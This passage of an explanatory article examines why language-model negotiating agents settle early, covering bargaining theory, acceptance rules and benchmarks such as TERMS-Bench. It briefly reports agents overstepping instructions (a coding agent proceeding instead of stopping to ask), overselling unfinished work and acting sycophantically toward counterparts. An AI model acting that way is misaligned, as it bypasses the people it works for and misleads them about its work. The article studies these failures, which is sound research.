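# Completion bias in language-model negotiators: why they settle early, what it costs and how to correct it

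## What it means for a negotiator to settle early

Software agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can bargain over prices and contract terms for the person or firm that deploys them. Some of these agents settle early, meaning that they accept an offer as soon as its terms look acceptable, even though the rules would let them keep asking for more. One suggested explanation is completion bias, in which the agent behaves as if finishing its task had a value of its own and treats a closed deal as a finished task. Early settlement alone doesn't show that an agent has this bias, because it can have other causes, such as misjudging what the other side would pay.

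Suppose a workshop can make a lamp for $40 and a customer would pay up to $100 for it. Each side has an agent, neither agent knows the other side's limit, and the rules allow ten rounds of offers. In round 2 the customer's agent offers $55, and the workshop's agent accepts.

The $40 and the $100 are the two parties' reservation values, the worst prices each should accept. The bargaining zone is the range between them, where both parties prefer a deal to no deal. A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks fail. Both outside options are zero here, since the workshop doesn't make the lamp and the customer keeps the money. (If the workshop had time for only one lamp and another customer had already promised $50 for it, its outside option would be worth $10 and its reservation value would rise to $50.) The surplus is the gain from a deal over both outside options. It is $60 at any price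 in the zone, because the price only divides it. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) defines the seller's surplus share as (p − s)/(b − s), where p is the agreed price, s the seller's reservation value and b the buyer's. At $55 the workshop gets $15 of the $60, a share of 25%. The round budget, the most rounds the rules allow, was ten, and the workshop's agent left eight unused.

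None of this proves that the workshop's agent made a mistake. It couldn't see the $100. It had an offer $15 above cost, and whether it should have accepted depended on what would have happened if it had refused.

### Accepting too soon, conceding too much, taking a bad deal

A negotiator settles early, in the strict sense, when it accepts an offer worth less than its continuation value, which is the expected payoff from continuing to bargain. Suppose that after refusing $55, the workshop's agent would have closed at $70 four times in five and otherwise got nothing. Continuing was then worth 0.8 × $30 = $24 on average, so the agent settled too early by accepting a gain of $15. If it would have closed at $70 only two times in five, continuing was worth $12, and the agent was right to accept even with eight rounds left.

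An agent can also lose the money through the offers it makes before it accepts anything. For example, the workshop's agent might open at $90 and drop to $58 on its next turn, while the customer's agent has only moved from $45 to $50. Bergemann and colleagues measure a seller's concession rate as the fraction of the distance to its reservation value that it gives up in a round. Here the seller gives up $32 of $50, or 64%. If the two sides then haggle until round 9 and close at $55, accepting may well be the best move left. Fast concession and early settlement still often occur together, because an agent that cuts its price quickly soon receives an offer that looks good enough.

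Accepting a deal worse than no deal is a different error from settling early. The workshop's agent makes this error if it sells at $35. It also makes it if it sells at any price to a customer who would pay no more than $30, because there is no bargaining zone with that customer. An agent that never makes this error can still settle early by selling at $55, which is better than no deal.

When a bargaining zone exists, the usual measure of success, the deal rate (the share of negotiations that end in agreement), does not reflect any of these losses. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 language-model agents through 1,800 price negotiations each, against a simulated counterpart whose hidden limits and decision rules the researchers had set. Where a bargaining zone existed, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached a deal 99.9% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 99.3%, but Doubao kept 52%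 of the surplus in its deals and Claude kept 70%. Where no zone existed, neither made a deal. Of the 13 agents, only Qwen3.6-Plus did, in 0.17% of those episodes.

A low surplus share doesn't show whether the agent accepted too soon or conceded too much on the way. Zhang and colleagues come closer to separating the two by sorting agents by the path of their offers, how often they close the deal themselves, and what they earn. They found that "accepter" and "anchor-and-concede" were separate styles, and that no agent changed style between types of counterpart. Style was also independent of self-restraint. Doubao compromised quickly but respected its limit when no good deal was available, whereas GLM-5.1 held out for strong terms but breached its reservation value in some episodes with no zone of possible agreement. "Accepter" only describes a habit, so showing that such an agent settled early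 also requires evidence that refusing would have earned it more.

Loss-making deals seem to be uncommon in somewhat older models too. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament of 15,000 negotiations among five models, sellers accepted a price below cost in 0% (OpenAI's o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1) of the cases without a bargaining zone. This may be partly because the instructions required every agent to check an offer against its limit before replying, but there is no comparable check against settling at $55.

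### How a language model comes to be bargaining

A language model takes part in such a game through a scaffold, the prompts, memory and code that turn a text generator into an agent. In Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, the model first receives standing instructions, called a system prompt, that give its role, its private reservation value, its payoff formula, a description of the item and some bargaining advice. The seller posts a price, the buyer replies, and they alternate for up to ten rounds. On each turn the model writes reasoning that the counterpart never sees, then issues up to three structured commands: offer a price, accept or reject the standing offer, send a message, look up past market prices, quit, or wait. Messages can persuade, but only offers and replies to them are binding. An acceptance ends the game at that price, while quitting or running out of rounds leaves both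 sides with nothing. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) does not separate messages from commitments in this way, because its models signal agreement with a fixed phrase inside an ordinary message. When Claude 2 played against itself, the two sides' private positions matched in 61% of games, but in only 26% of games did they match and both sides also use the phrase. This gap makes it hard to say how many games ended in a deal, let alone in which round.

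The model inside the scaffold is trained in two stages. The first produces a base model, which predicts the next piece of text. The second, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant or agent, usually through some mixture of imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses, which for a negotiator might be transcripts of good bargaining. In preference training, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developers adjust the first model until its responses score well. Reinforcement learning on outcomes uses a rule instead of human judgements. The model attempts a task many times, the rule scores each result, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. A rule that rewards closing a deal can favour accepting at a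 different point from one that rewards profit.

### Where the phrase comes from

"Completion bias" was first used about people at work. According to Lifehacker, two business-school professors, Francesca Gino and Bradley Staats, used it for a general audience to describe how the pleasure of finishing things can lead people to choose small, easy tasks over important ones. In *Task Selection and Workload*, KC, Staats and colleagues (2017) used a narrower term, "Task Completion Bias", for doctors' tendency to pick easier cases when the workload rose. They found this tendency in two years of records from a hospital emergency department, covering more than 90,000 patient encounters. It raised output in the short run, but the doctors who showed it most were less productive over the long run.

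A theory of negotiators would borrow this work's account of the motive, which is its less secure part. The 2017 paper used a laboratory experiment to trace the habit to the good feeling of finishing something. The journal version of *Task Selection and Workload* (2020), with six years of hospital data, renames the behaviour "task completion preference" and attributes it to fatigue and a sense of progress. Many Co-Authors is a site where Gino's collaborators record who handled the data in their joint papers. Her three co-authors report there that she helped collect the laboratory data but not the hospital data, and that they never had the raw laboratory data.

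The doctors also faced a different choice: they decided which task to do next, while a negotiator decides when to stop its current one. KC and colleagues cite an earlier finding that is closer to the negotiator's case. People may pay off a small debt in full while leaving a larger one at a higher interest rate, which costs them money just to close an account.

No published study appears to apply the term "completion bias" to AI negotiators, and its use for other AI agents is informal. *The Completion Bias*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a coding agent that chose a branch of the code by itself when its instructions were to stop and ask. M-CARE's *Completion Bias* (2026), a case report on a personal website, describes an agent that finished all 289 of its tasks in a month, including 78 that it should have changed or dropped. Both agents carried on when they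 should have stopped, whereas a negotiator that settles early stops too soon. The same motive could produce both behaviours, but evidence that agents carry on too long is only weak evidence that negotiators settle early.

The research literature uses several related terms. Bergemann and colleagues describe a "deal-closing bias" that reinforcement learning introduced into the models they trained. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a study of agents shopping in a simulated market, uses "proposal bias" for taking the first proposal that arrives. Every model tested did this to some degree, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did it 100% of the time in certain conditions. This is close to early settlement, but the shopper gives up the chance to compare sellers rather than another round with the same seller. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) uses "compliance bias" for agents that proceed when they ought to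 pause, and argues that it arises partly because human raters like confident, task-completing answers. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) offers a similar possible explanation for why agents oversell unfinished work, which is that post-training may reward the appearance of completion. Its experiments measure the overselling but not its cause.

### The human pull towards agreement

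Psychologists have studied a similar tendency in people for longer, mostly by looking at deals that are worse than no deal. In *Avoiding the Agreement Trap*, Taya Cohen and colleagues gave negotiators a real-estate transaction in which the right choice was to walk away. Teams of two or three walked away significantly more often than individuals.

In *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion* (2016), Ece Tuncel and colleagues studied why negotiators accept deals that are bad for them. As Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation Mistakes* recounts, participants chose nine times between a split of points that favoured the other party and one that favoured themselves. When the options were labelled "Option A" and "Option B", participants chose the split that was worse for them 3.99% of the time. When the same splits were labelled "Agreement" and "Impasse", the figure rose to 24.55%. The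 payoffs were unchanged, so the labels must have caused the increase. Further experiments indicated that dislike of impasse was a stronger motive than liking for agreement. In a face-to-face exercise that counted towards MBA students' grades, one side accepted a deal against its own interest in about 75% of the pairs that agreed.

People may fall into the trap because they misread the situation rather than because they want a deal. *The agreement bias in negotiation*, which reports experiments with the same design as Cohen's, includes faulty judgement among the explanations its results support. The exercises themselves may also push people towards agreement, as the review *Negotiation Impasses* (2022) found when it examined the tasks researchers use to study breakdowns. A language-model agent may likewise settle at $55 because it thinks the customer has little more to give, or because its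 prompt reads like a request for a deal.

### A version of the hypothesis that could be false

In the lamp example, completion bias would mean that the workshop's agent accepts $55 because it gets a bonus from closing the deal, on top of the $15 profit. The size of this bonus, v, is the amount of profit the agent would give up to get it. How large v must be to explain the agent's acceptance depends on what the agent has to do to earn it.

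Suppose first that any deal earns the bonus v, whenever it closes. Accepting now is worth 15 + v. Continuing to bargain is worth 24 + 0.8v, because the agent still has a four-in-five chance of collecting the bonus later. The agent then settles early only if v exceeds $45. That is implausibly large, because in the last round an agent with such a bonus would give the lamp away for nothing rather than finish without a deal. Now suppose that only finishing at once earns the bonus. The agent then settles early if v exceeds $9. When talks are unlikely to break down, a preference for ending the task therefore explains early settlement better than a simple liking for deals.

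Zhang and colleagues found almost no loss-making deals, which is evidence against a large bonus, but not decisive evidence. Their agents had the reservation value as a hard rule, so a smaller bonus could still have influenced them at every price above it.

The label experiment suggests a more direct test, which would keep the payoffs, the counterpart's offers and the round budget fixed and change only what counts as finishing. One group of agents would be told that reporting "no deal" also completes the assignment, and the other that only a signed deal does. If agents have a completion bias, the acceptance threshold, meaning the lowest payoff an agent will accept at a given point, should be lower in the second group. If the threshold doesn't change over a fair number of games, that would be evidence against the hypothesis for that agent.

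To check separately for misjudgement, a tester can tell the workshop's agent, truthfully, that refusing $55 is worth $24 on average. If the agent now refuses, it had probably misjudged its prospects. If it still accepts, it has some other reason, which could be completion bias, avoiding the one-in-five chance of ending with nothing, or sycophancy, a trained tendency to please the other party at the expense of the task.

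## How to tell whether an agent accepted too soon

An agent should accept an offer only if it is worth at least the continuation value. In the lamp example, this value was assumed to be $24. In most negotiations nobody knows it, so a tester has to estimate it from a model of what the other side will do next, or from an experiment in which the bargaining continues.

### Working out the value of refusing

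Suppose a seller has an item that costs it nothing and receives one offer a round for five rounds. Each offer is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, regardless of earlier offers, and the seller can't return to an offer it has refused. Backward induction solves this by working from the last round back to the first.

In round 5 the seller should accept any offer, because refusing it leaves them with nothing. That offer will be $50 on average, so V(1), the value of having one offer left, is $50. In round 4 the seller should therefore accept anything above $50. Half of all offers are above $50, and those average $75. The other half of the time the seller refuses and gets $50 on average in round 5. So V(2) = 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 50 = $62.5.

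The same steps work for any number of offers n. The seller accepts the next offer if it is above V(n−1), which happens with probability 1 − V(n−1)/100, and the offers it accepts average (100 + V(n−1))/2. Otherwise it refuses and is left with V(n−1). Adding the two cases gives

V(n) = (100² + V(n−1)²) / 200

so V(3) is about $69.5, V(4) $74.2 and V(5) $77.5. A seller that refuses in round 1 still has four offers to come, so it should refuse anything below $74.2.

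| Round | Lowest offer to accept | The same, with a 10% chance of breakdown after each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $74.2 | $60.2 |
| 2 | $69.5 | $58.2 |
| 3 | $62.5 | $54.1 |
| 4 | $50.0 | $45.0 |
| 5 | anything | anything |

A seller that always takes the first offer earns $50 on average, over a third less than the $77.5 that the best policy earns. But a seller that waits for an offer above $50, and takes any offer in round 5, earns $73.4. An agent therefore loses far more by having no threshold than by having one that is much too low in the early rounds.

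Even the best policy leaves rounds unused. It accepts in round 1 in 26% of games, reaches round 5 in only 16%, and uses 2.7 rounds on average.

If the buyer has a one-in-ten chance of walking away after a refusal, the first-round threshold falls from $74.2 to $60.2 (right-hand column of the table). A seller that accepts $65 in round 1 is then right to do so, but it has settled too early if the buyer is certain to stay. The seller may also wrongly believe that this risk exists. An observer can't distinguish that false belief from a completion bias that makes finishing at once worth about $14 to the seller, because both lower the first-round threshold by the same amount.

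Real bargaining is harder than this example because the next offer depends on what the agent does. A firm refusal may bring a better offer, and a large concession may teach the counterpart to wait for another. The rule for accepting stays the same, but the continuation value now depends on how the counterpart reacts and how well the agent plays later.

### When an immediate deal is the right one

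In a standard economic model of bargaining, rational players agree in the first round. The model is Ariel Rubinstein's alternating-offers game (1982), in which two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money. Each knows the other's preferences, and every round of delay multiplies the money's value by a fraction d.

Suppose the proposer expects a share x. The responder will propose in the next round and could get x then, which is worth d·x to it now. The proposer therefore offers d·x and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − d·x, which gives x = 1/(1 + d). The responder accepts at once because refusing would not get it more. If d is 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6% and the responder 47.4%. In the lamp example, if both agents knew that the workshop's cost was $40 and the customer's maximum was $100, the customer's agent would open at $68.42 and the workshop's agent would accept. A limit of ten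 rounds would change the split, but they would still agree in round 1.

When two sides know each other's limits, accepting in round 1 or 2 may be the best move according to bargaining theory. The case for accepting early is weaker when they don't, because they learn those limits through refusals and counter-offers. Even then, unused rounds are evidence that the agent settled too soon only if delay does the agent little harm, refusing is unlikely to end the talks, and the counterpart would still have conceded something. If the customer will pay at most $55, for example, the workshop's agent loses nothing by accepting that offer in round 2.

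### Acceptance rules in automated negotiation

Negotiating software existed long before language models, and each program needed an explicit rule for when to accept an offer. Researchers call this rule an acceptance condition, as in Tim Baarslag and colleagues' *Effective acceptance conditions in real-time automated negotiation* (2014). Under one common condition, the program accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the one it is about to make. Under another, it accepts any offer above a threshold that falls as the deadline approaches.

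De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, ran a tournament that shows how much the details of these rules matter. Nine programs bargained over freight prices in a simulated market, as shippers and as carriers, with six turns for each side. Their simplest program, called R, uses a falling threshold. Leaving aside a cushion that R adds above its floor, the threshold is

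floor + (target − floor) × (1 − t/T)²

where t is the current turn and T the number of turns available. On its last turn R takes anything above the floor. If the workshop's agent used this rule over ten rounds, with a floor of $40 and a target of $90, its threshold would be $72 in round 2, $58 in round 4 and $52.50 in round 5. It would refuse $55 in round 2 and accept the same offer in round 5.

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues describe this threshold as falling slowly at first and then quickly, but squaring the remaining time makes most of the drop happen early. The best policy's threshold in the five-round example does fall slowly at first. With a floor of zero and a target of $100, R's formula would set thresholds of $64, $36, $16, $4 and $0 in that example, and a seller using them would earn $70.5 on average. A seller who holds to $50 until the last round earns more, so a rule designed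 to prevent early settlement can also cause it.

Another program in the tournament, RV, adds an estimate of the continuation value, which is the value of bargaining further. It scores every price from 0 at its floor to 1 at its target. To estimate the continuation value, it averages the scores of the offer on the table and its own last offer, multiplies the average by the square root of the fraction of turns left, and adjusts the result for how its other negotiations are going. Suppose the workshop's agent used this estimate in round 2, without the adjustment for other negotiations. An offer of $55 scores 0.30. If the agent's own last price was $90, the continuation value is 0.58 and it refuses. If it has already dropped to $58, the continuation value is just under 0.30 and it accepts. Fast concession can lead to early settlement in this way, because lowering the agent's own price also lowers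 its estimate of what further bargaining is worth.

The researchers had a similar problem while building a third program, which learned to make offers by imitating a stronger one. It accepted far too early when it compared the standing offer with the price it planned to ask next, so they had it use the last price it had actually asked. It probably accepted early because the planned price already included its next concession, which made continuing to negotiate look less valuable than it was. The program was a set of decision trees, with no language model and no training on human approval, so an agent can evidently settle early just because it misjudges the value of continuing.

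### Testing an acceptance by undoing it

A test of a language-model agent starts with a log of each negotiation that records the share of the round budget used, the agent's surplus share, its concession on each turn, the counterpart's hidden limit and which side accepted. Recording which side accepted matters because a negotiation can also be very short when the agent's opening offer is too generous. One of the tournament's programs, as a shipper, opened at about 94% of the most it was allowed to pay, and its counterparts accepted instantly.

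These figures can suggest that an agent settled early, but to confirm it the tester has to find out what refusing would have earned. If the counterpart is simulated, the tester can restore the transcript and both sides' private information as they stood just before the agent accepted. The tester then blocks the acceptance, makes the agent send one more counter-offer, and lets the negotiation run to its end. The agent is free to accept on its next turn. The tester repeats this many times and compares the average payoff with the payoff from the offer the agent originally accepted.

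Smaller losses take more restarts to detect. In the lamp example, each refusal of $55 brings either $30 or nothing, with a standard deviation of $12. With 30 restarts, a tester can estimate the average to within about $2, enough to detect a loss of $9. Detecting a loss of $1 at about the usual 5% significance level would take nearly 600 restarts.

The choice of counter-offer also matters, because a demand for $100 might end the talks and make the original acceptance look wise. It is better to fix a rule in advance, such as having the agent repeat its last price or choose any price with the option to accept switched off.

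Hindsight can make a reasonable acceptance look premature. If the customer would have paid $100, refusing $55 will nearly always look right afterwards, but the agent couldn't see the $100. A fair test therefore averages over many negotiations in which the hidden limits vary as they would in practice. It includes every acceptance, even those where the customer would not have paid more. If blocking acceptances raises the average payoff, the agent settles early.

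The estimate is conservative because the agent may use the extra rounds badly. If it concedes heavily after being stopped from accepting, its decision to accept will seem right, even though a better negotiator would have gained by refusing.

The test is also worth running in reverse, by making the agent accept offers that it refused. If this raises its payoff about as often as the original test does, the agent has poor judgement in general rather than a particular bias towards closing. Human counterparts can't be reset to an earlier point in a negotiation, so a tester can instead block the agent's first acceptance in a random half of the negotiations and compare the two halves.

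### Why the deal rate misleads

Counting deals takes less work than most ways of telling whether an agent accepted too soon, but it leaves out how much the agent earns from each deal. If walking away pays nothing, an agent's average payoff is its deal rate multiplied by its average payoff per deal. If a workshop's lamps cost $40 each to make, an agent that sells one to every customer at $45 has a deal rate of 100% and earns $5 per customer. An agent that sells to four in five customers at $70 has a deal rate of 80% but earns an average of $24 per customer.

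De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine older language models on their own computer, for 40 simulated days in each role. As a carrier, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 found a partner every day, and its price averaged $136 below the route's reference price. The two strongest conventional programs in the same markets also found a partner every day, at $64 and $69 above the reference price. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 found a partner on only 82% of days and averaged $25 above the reference price. Each shipper ranked the carriers it had agreed terms with by price, lowest first, so a carrier could raise its success rate by charging less.

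These results show what the success rate misses, but they aren't clear evidence that the models settled early. The rules allowed carriers to accept prices somewhat below the reference price, while the scoring treated such deals as worse than having no partner. A model that took the bottom of its permitted range as its true limit could have accepted a losing price without any completion bias. Days without a partner also scored zero, so a very small model that found a partner on only 38% of days scored better than Qwen, averaging $18 below the reference price.

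### TERMS-Bench

Zhang and colleagues designed TERMS-Bench to measure more than the deal rate. In most tests of this kind, two language models bargain with each other, so either could be responsible for a poor result. TERMS-Bench avoids this problem by using a simulated counterpart whose prices, acceptances and exits follow a fixed formula. A language model, GPT-5.2, only puts the counterpart's decisions into words.

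Each counterpart has a hidden type, made up of a reservation value, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Four of the six families of counterpart combine two properties: how strongly the counterpart reacts to the agent's recent offers and whether its tone reveals its stance. The fifth family is noisy, and the sixth is mostly aggressive and always applies pressure. Each family appears in 100 episodes with an ordinary bargaining zone, 100 with a zone and a more urgent counterpart, and 100 with no zone, for a total of 1,800 episodes per agent. The agent is the buyer in half of the episodes and opens the negotiation in half. All agents face the same set of counterparts.

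The formula can be used to calculate what an agent gains by refusing an offer. A neutral counterpart of medium urgency moves about 26% of the remaining distance to its limit with each new offer, as long as the agent holds firm. If the customer's agent in the lamp example behaved like this, its offer would rise from $55 to about $67, $75 and then $82 over three refusals. Counterparts move more slowly when the agent concedes quickly, and some of the aggressive ones stop moving altogether if the agent has been giving up 10% of the price range per round.

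Zhang and colleagues report six main measures:

- surplus efficiency, the agent's share of the surplus averaged over all episodes with a bargaining zone, counting no deal as zero
- the deal rate in those episodes
- the surplus share in the deals the agent made
- the rate of false agreements, meaning deals made where no zone existed
- belief error, which averages the agent's errors about the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance
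- critical violations, the share of episodes in which the agent broke a price bound, breached its own limit or tried an invalid action.

They also compare each agent with a reference policy that they calculated by backward induction from the counterpart's formula. As a baseline, they ran three simple scripts that concede 1%, 10% or 30% of the remaining distance to their own limit with each offer. The table leaves out false agreements because only Qwen3.6-Plus made any.

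| Agent | Deal rate | Surplus share in deals | Surplus efficiency | Belief error | Critical violations | Share of reference policy's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 | 0.222 | 0% | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 | 0.218 | 1.33% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 | 0.229 | 0% | 72.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.8% | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.260 | 0.06% | 69.9% |
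| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 | 0.271 | 0% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 0.633 | 0.618 | 0.228 | 0.61% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.228 | 0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.237 | 2.06% | 67.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 | 0.212 | 1.50% | 65.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1% | 0.614 | 0.597 | 0.236 | 0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 | 0.242 | 0% | 59.4% |
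| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.247 | 0.06% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 | 0.251 | 0% | 22.2% |
| Script, 30% | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 | – | 0% | 42.7% |
| Script, 10% | 94.5% | 0.307 | 0.290 | – | 0% | 33.3% |
| Script, 1% | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 | – | 0% | 31.3% |

The script that concedes 30% at a time has the same deal rate as Doubao, the highest among the language models, and a higher rate than either Claude model, but it keeps only 39% of the surplus in its deals. The results also suggest that stubbornness isn't the cure for early settlement, since the script that barely concedes kept the least surplus. This may be partly because aggressive counterparts are less willing to accept an offer from an agent that hardly concedes.

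The ranking doesn't depend much on the artificial prices. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on eleven of the models, using price histories for 831 Amazon products, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

**Misjudgement or a pull to close.** Zhang and colleagues ran experiments that bear on why agents leave money behind. In one condition, they gave agents the correct probabilities for the counterpart's type, calculated from its behaviour so far. In another, they told agents the type outright. The probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the reference policy, and only 18% of the gap for Grok 4.20. Being told the type closed the rest of the gap for Grok and took Claude Opus 4.7 past the reference policy, which is possible because that policy rests on a simplified grid of types and prices.

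These two agents earned much more once they knew what the counterpart would pay. That is some evidence against completion bias as the main reason for their losses, because a strong bias toward finishing should have persisted despite the extra information. But an agent that knows the customer's limit is $100 can ask for $95 straight away, and may finish quickly and profitably. It no longer has to choose between closing and earning more, so the experiment can't rule out a bias that only operates when the agent is unsure of the limit. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 was more mixed, as 29% of its gap remained after it knew the counterpart's type. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 98%, but that model failed to close nearly half of its feasible deals, so settling too readily is unlikely to be its main problem.

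All 13 agents also earned less against counterparts whose language revealed their stance than against neutral-toned counterparts with the same price rules. The loss ranged from about 1 to 6 percentage points of the surplus and was statistically significant for nine agents. Zhang and colleagues think that warm language led agents to concede too much and that pressure made them brittle. This fits sycophancy somewhat better than completion bias, since a tendency to finish tasks shouldn't depend on how friendly the other side sounds.

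TERMS-Bench comes close to meeting the conditions under which unused rounds are evidence that an agent accepted too soon. In the main test, there is no penalty for delay, and the counterpart never withdraws a price or replaces it with a worse one. The counterpart can't walk away before round 5 of 10, and after that it does so only if the agent's offer is beyond its limit. So during the first four rounds, an agent can repeat its own last price and lose nothing, provided that price is still better for it than the counterpart's current price. Accepting in those rounds almost always gives up a risk-free chance of a better deal.

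Counting how often each agent accepted in the first four rounds would therefore measure early settlement directly, but this count isn't among the paper's six main measures. For games in which the seller opens, the paper plots each agent's average offers up to its average closing round, but these averages don't show how many deals closed very early, or how many of those the agent itself closed.

Acceptances can also be checked against the reference policy, which applies the exact form of the acceptance rule by comparing the payoff from accepting the standing price with the expected payoff from each possible counter-offer. Its continuation values are generous because it observes the counterpart's stance signals directly, rather than inferring them from messages, and plays well in later rounds. An acceptance that passes this check was therefore almost certainly sound, but one that fails may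 still have been right given how the agent would have played on. The restart test measures the payoff the agent would have got by playing on, so running both tests on the same acceptances would give an upper and a lower estimate of the payoff lost by each.

A good score in this simulator wouldn't show that an agent would accept at the right time elsewhere. An agent could score well here by refusing every offer for four rounds, but a real customer might leave. In an extension of the benchmark, the agent runs a business over a series of negotiations and is charged for every round played. Refusing every offer for four rounds would cost money there, and accepting early would sometimes be correct.

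## What multi-round games show about when models settle

Language models usually reach a deal in experimental bargaining games, but often on poor terms. Whether they accept too soon is much less clear. Most studies report the terms and whether the two sides agreed, but few report how many of the permitted rounds the models used. None of the results below come from an experiment that made an agent refuse an offer it had accepted and measured what it earned afterwards. In some games the models lost money by making generous offers. In one they often accepted the first proposal, and in others the deals were bad but the results don't show why.

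### How many rounds models use

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations using nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer had private information about demand for the goods. Each round of delay reduced what a deal was worth. The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and took 2.98 rounds on average.

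Liang and Xu compare this with an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better given what it knows and what it can infer from the other's offers. Equilibrium players would agree after 1.25 rounds on average, so by that standard the models settled late. Before counting delay, the models captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. Delay then cost 21–34% of that maximum, depending on how patient the two sides were. Liang and Xu treat the charge for delay as a stress test rather than an estimate of what waiting costs a real firm, so the size of this loss matters less than the number of rounds.

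The weaker models may sometimes have settled early, even though the average doesn't show it. The strongest group took 3.25 rounds and, before counting delay, captured 98.9% of the possible surplus. The weakest took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%. Liang and Xu suggest that the stronger models used rejected proposals to search for a better contract, instead of settling for a rule-of-thumb offer in the first round. But half a round is a small difference, and the weaker models may have captured less simply because they calculated badly. In 19.2% of their negotiations they accepted a contract that lost money for one side, which the strongest models never did.

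When Liang and Xu removed the charge for delay from the prompts, the bargaining took longer. If the agents had been settling only because of a tendency to finish, removing the charge should not have slowed them.

Models don't seem to finish much faster than people either. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people who had negotiated the same house sale. The seller could go no lower than $225,000 and the buyer no higher than $235,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations. When the two sides could write freely, people took 5.6 turns and the models 5.0 to 6.2.

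Prices differed much more than the number of turns. People settled at a median of $230,000, the middle of the bargaining zone. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini took 5.0 and 5.3 turns to settle at $225,000, which leaves the seller with no surplus. Finishing half a turn sooner can't easily explain losing the whole surplus. A general bias toward closing a deal can't easily explain it either, because the same model kept the whole surplus when it was the buyer.

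A more likely cause for GPT-4.1-mini is that its sellers often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. Once a buyer knows the seller will take $225,000, the seller may not get a better price by refusing, so accepting may be its best remaining move. These results show that sellers got poor deals and probably conceded quickly, but not that they accepted early.

### Measuring the shape of concessions

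Shah and colleagues also propose two measures of how a negotiator concedes. They fit an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

y(x) = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

Here y is the offer at turn x. The tanh function is nearly flat, then steep, then nearly flat again. The parameter a sets how abruptly the negotiator moves, b is half the total distance it moves, c shifts the move earlier or later, and d is the offer halfway through the move.

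Burstiness is the size of a multiplied by b, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations. It measures how fast the negotiator concedes at its fastest. The Concession-Rigidity Index is

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| · T)

where T is the number of turns. The quantity 1.32/|a| is the length of the steep stretch in turns, and a little over half of the total movement happens there. Suppose the workshop's agent in the lamp example comes down from $90 to $58 during a ten-round negotiation. If |a| is 1, the steep stretch lasts 1.3 rounds and the index is 0.87. If |a| is 0.2, the stretch lasts 6.6 rounds and the index is 0.34. A high value means that the agent held still for most of the talks and conceded in one short burst.

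Neither measure depends on c, so neither can distinguish a burst in round 2 from a burst in round 8. They are therefore unsuitable for detecting early concession, although Shah and colleagues sometimes use them for that. People scored 0.64 on the index as buyers and 0.72 as sellers. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, which the researchers take as a sign of over-compliance. But that buyer's offers centred on $225,000, the price it paid, so it can hardly have conceded anything. The GPT-4.1-mini seller, which gave up the whole surplus, scored 0.58, much closer to the human figures. The curve also has four free parameters, and a negotiation of five or six turns yields only about three to six offers per side to fit them to.

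Six further scenarios, in which Shah and colleagues changed each side's outside option and time pressure, are more informative. The models' prices didn't follow these changes in any sensible way. With full market details, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 both when the seller was in a weak position and when the buyer was. An agent that compared each offer with its continuation value would hold out for a better price when it had a good alternative and plenty of time. These two models seem to have aimed for a fixed price instead, which can look like early settlement when that price is a bad one.

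### Generous offers in a trading game

The evidence for excessive concession is stronger in a game without any conversation. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player privately values chips of every other colour at between $0.10 and $1.00. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another. Both gain if the first trades a blue chip for one of the second's green chips. Each player proposes three swaps during the game, and the other two accept or reject each one. If both accept, one of them, chosen at random, gets the trade.

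The 216 human participants played only with one another. The researchers then reran the same starting positions with groups of GPT-4o, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and groups of purpose-built programs that used Bayesian statistics. Each program listed the values the other players might have, removed those that the players' replies ruled out, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

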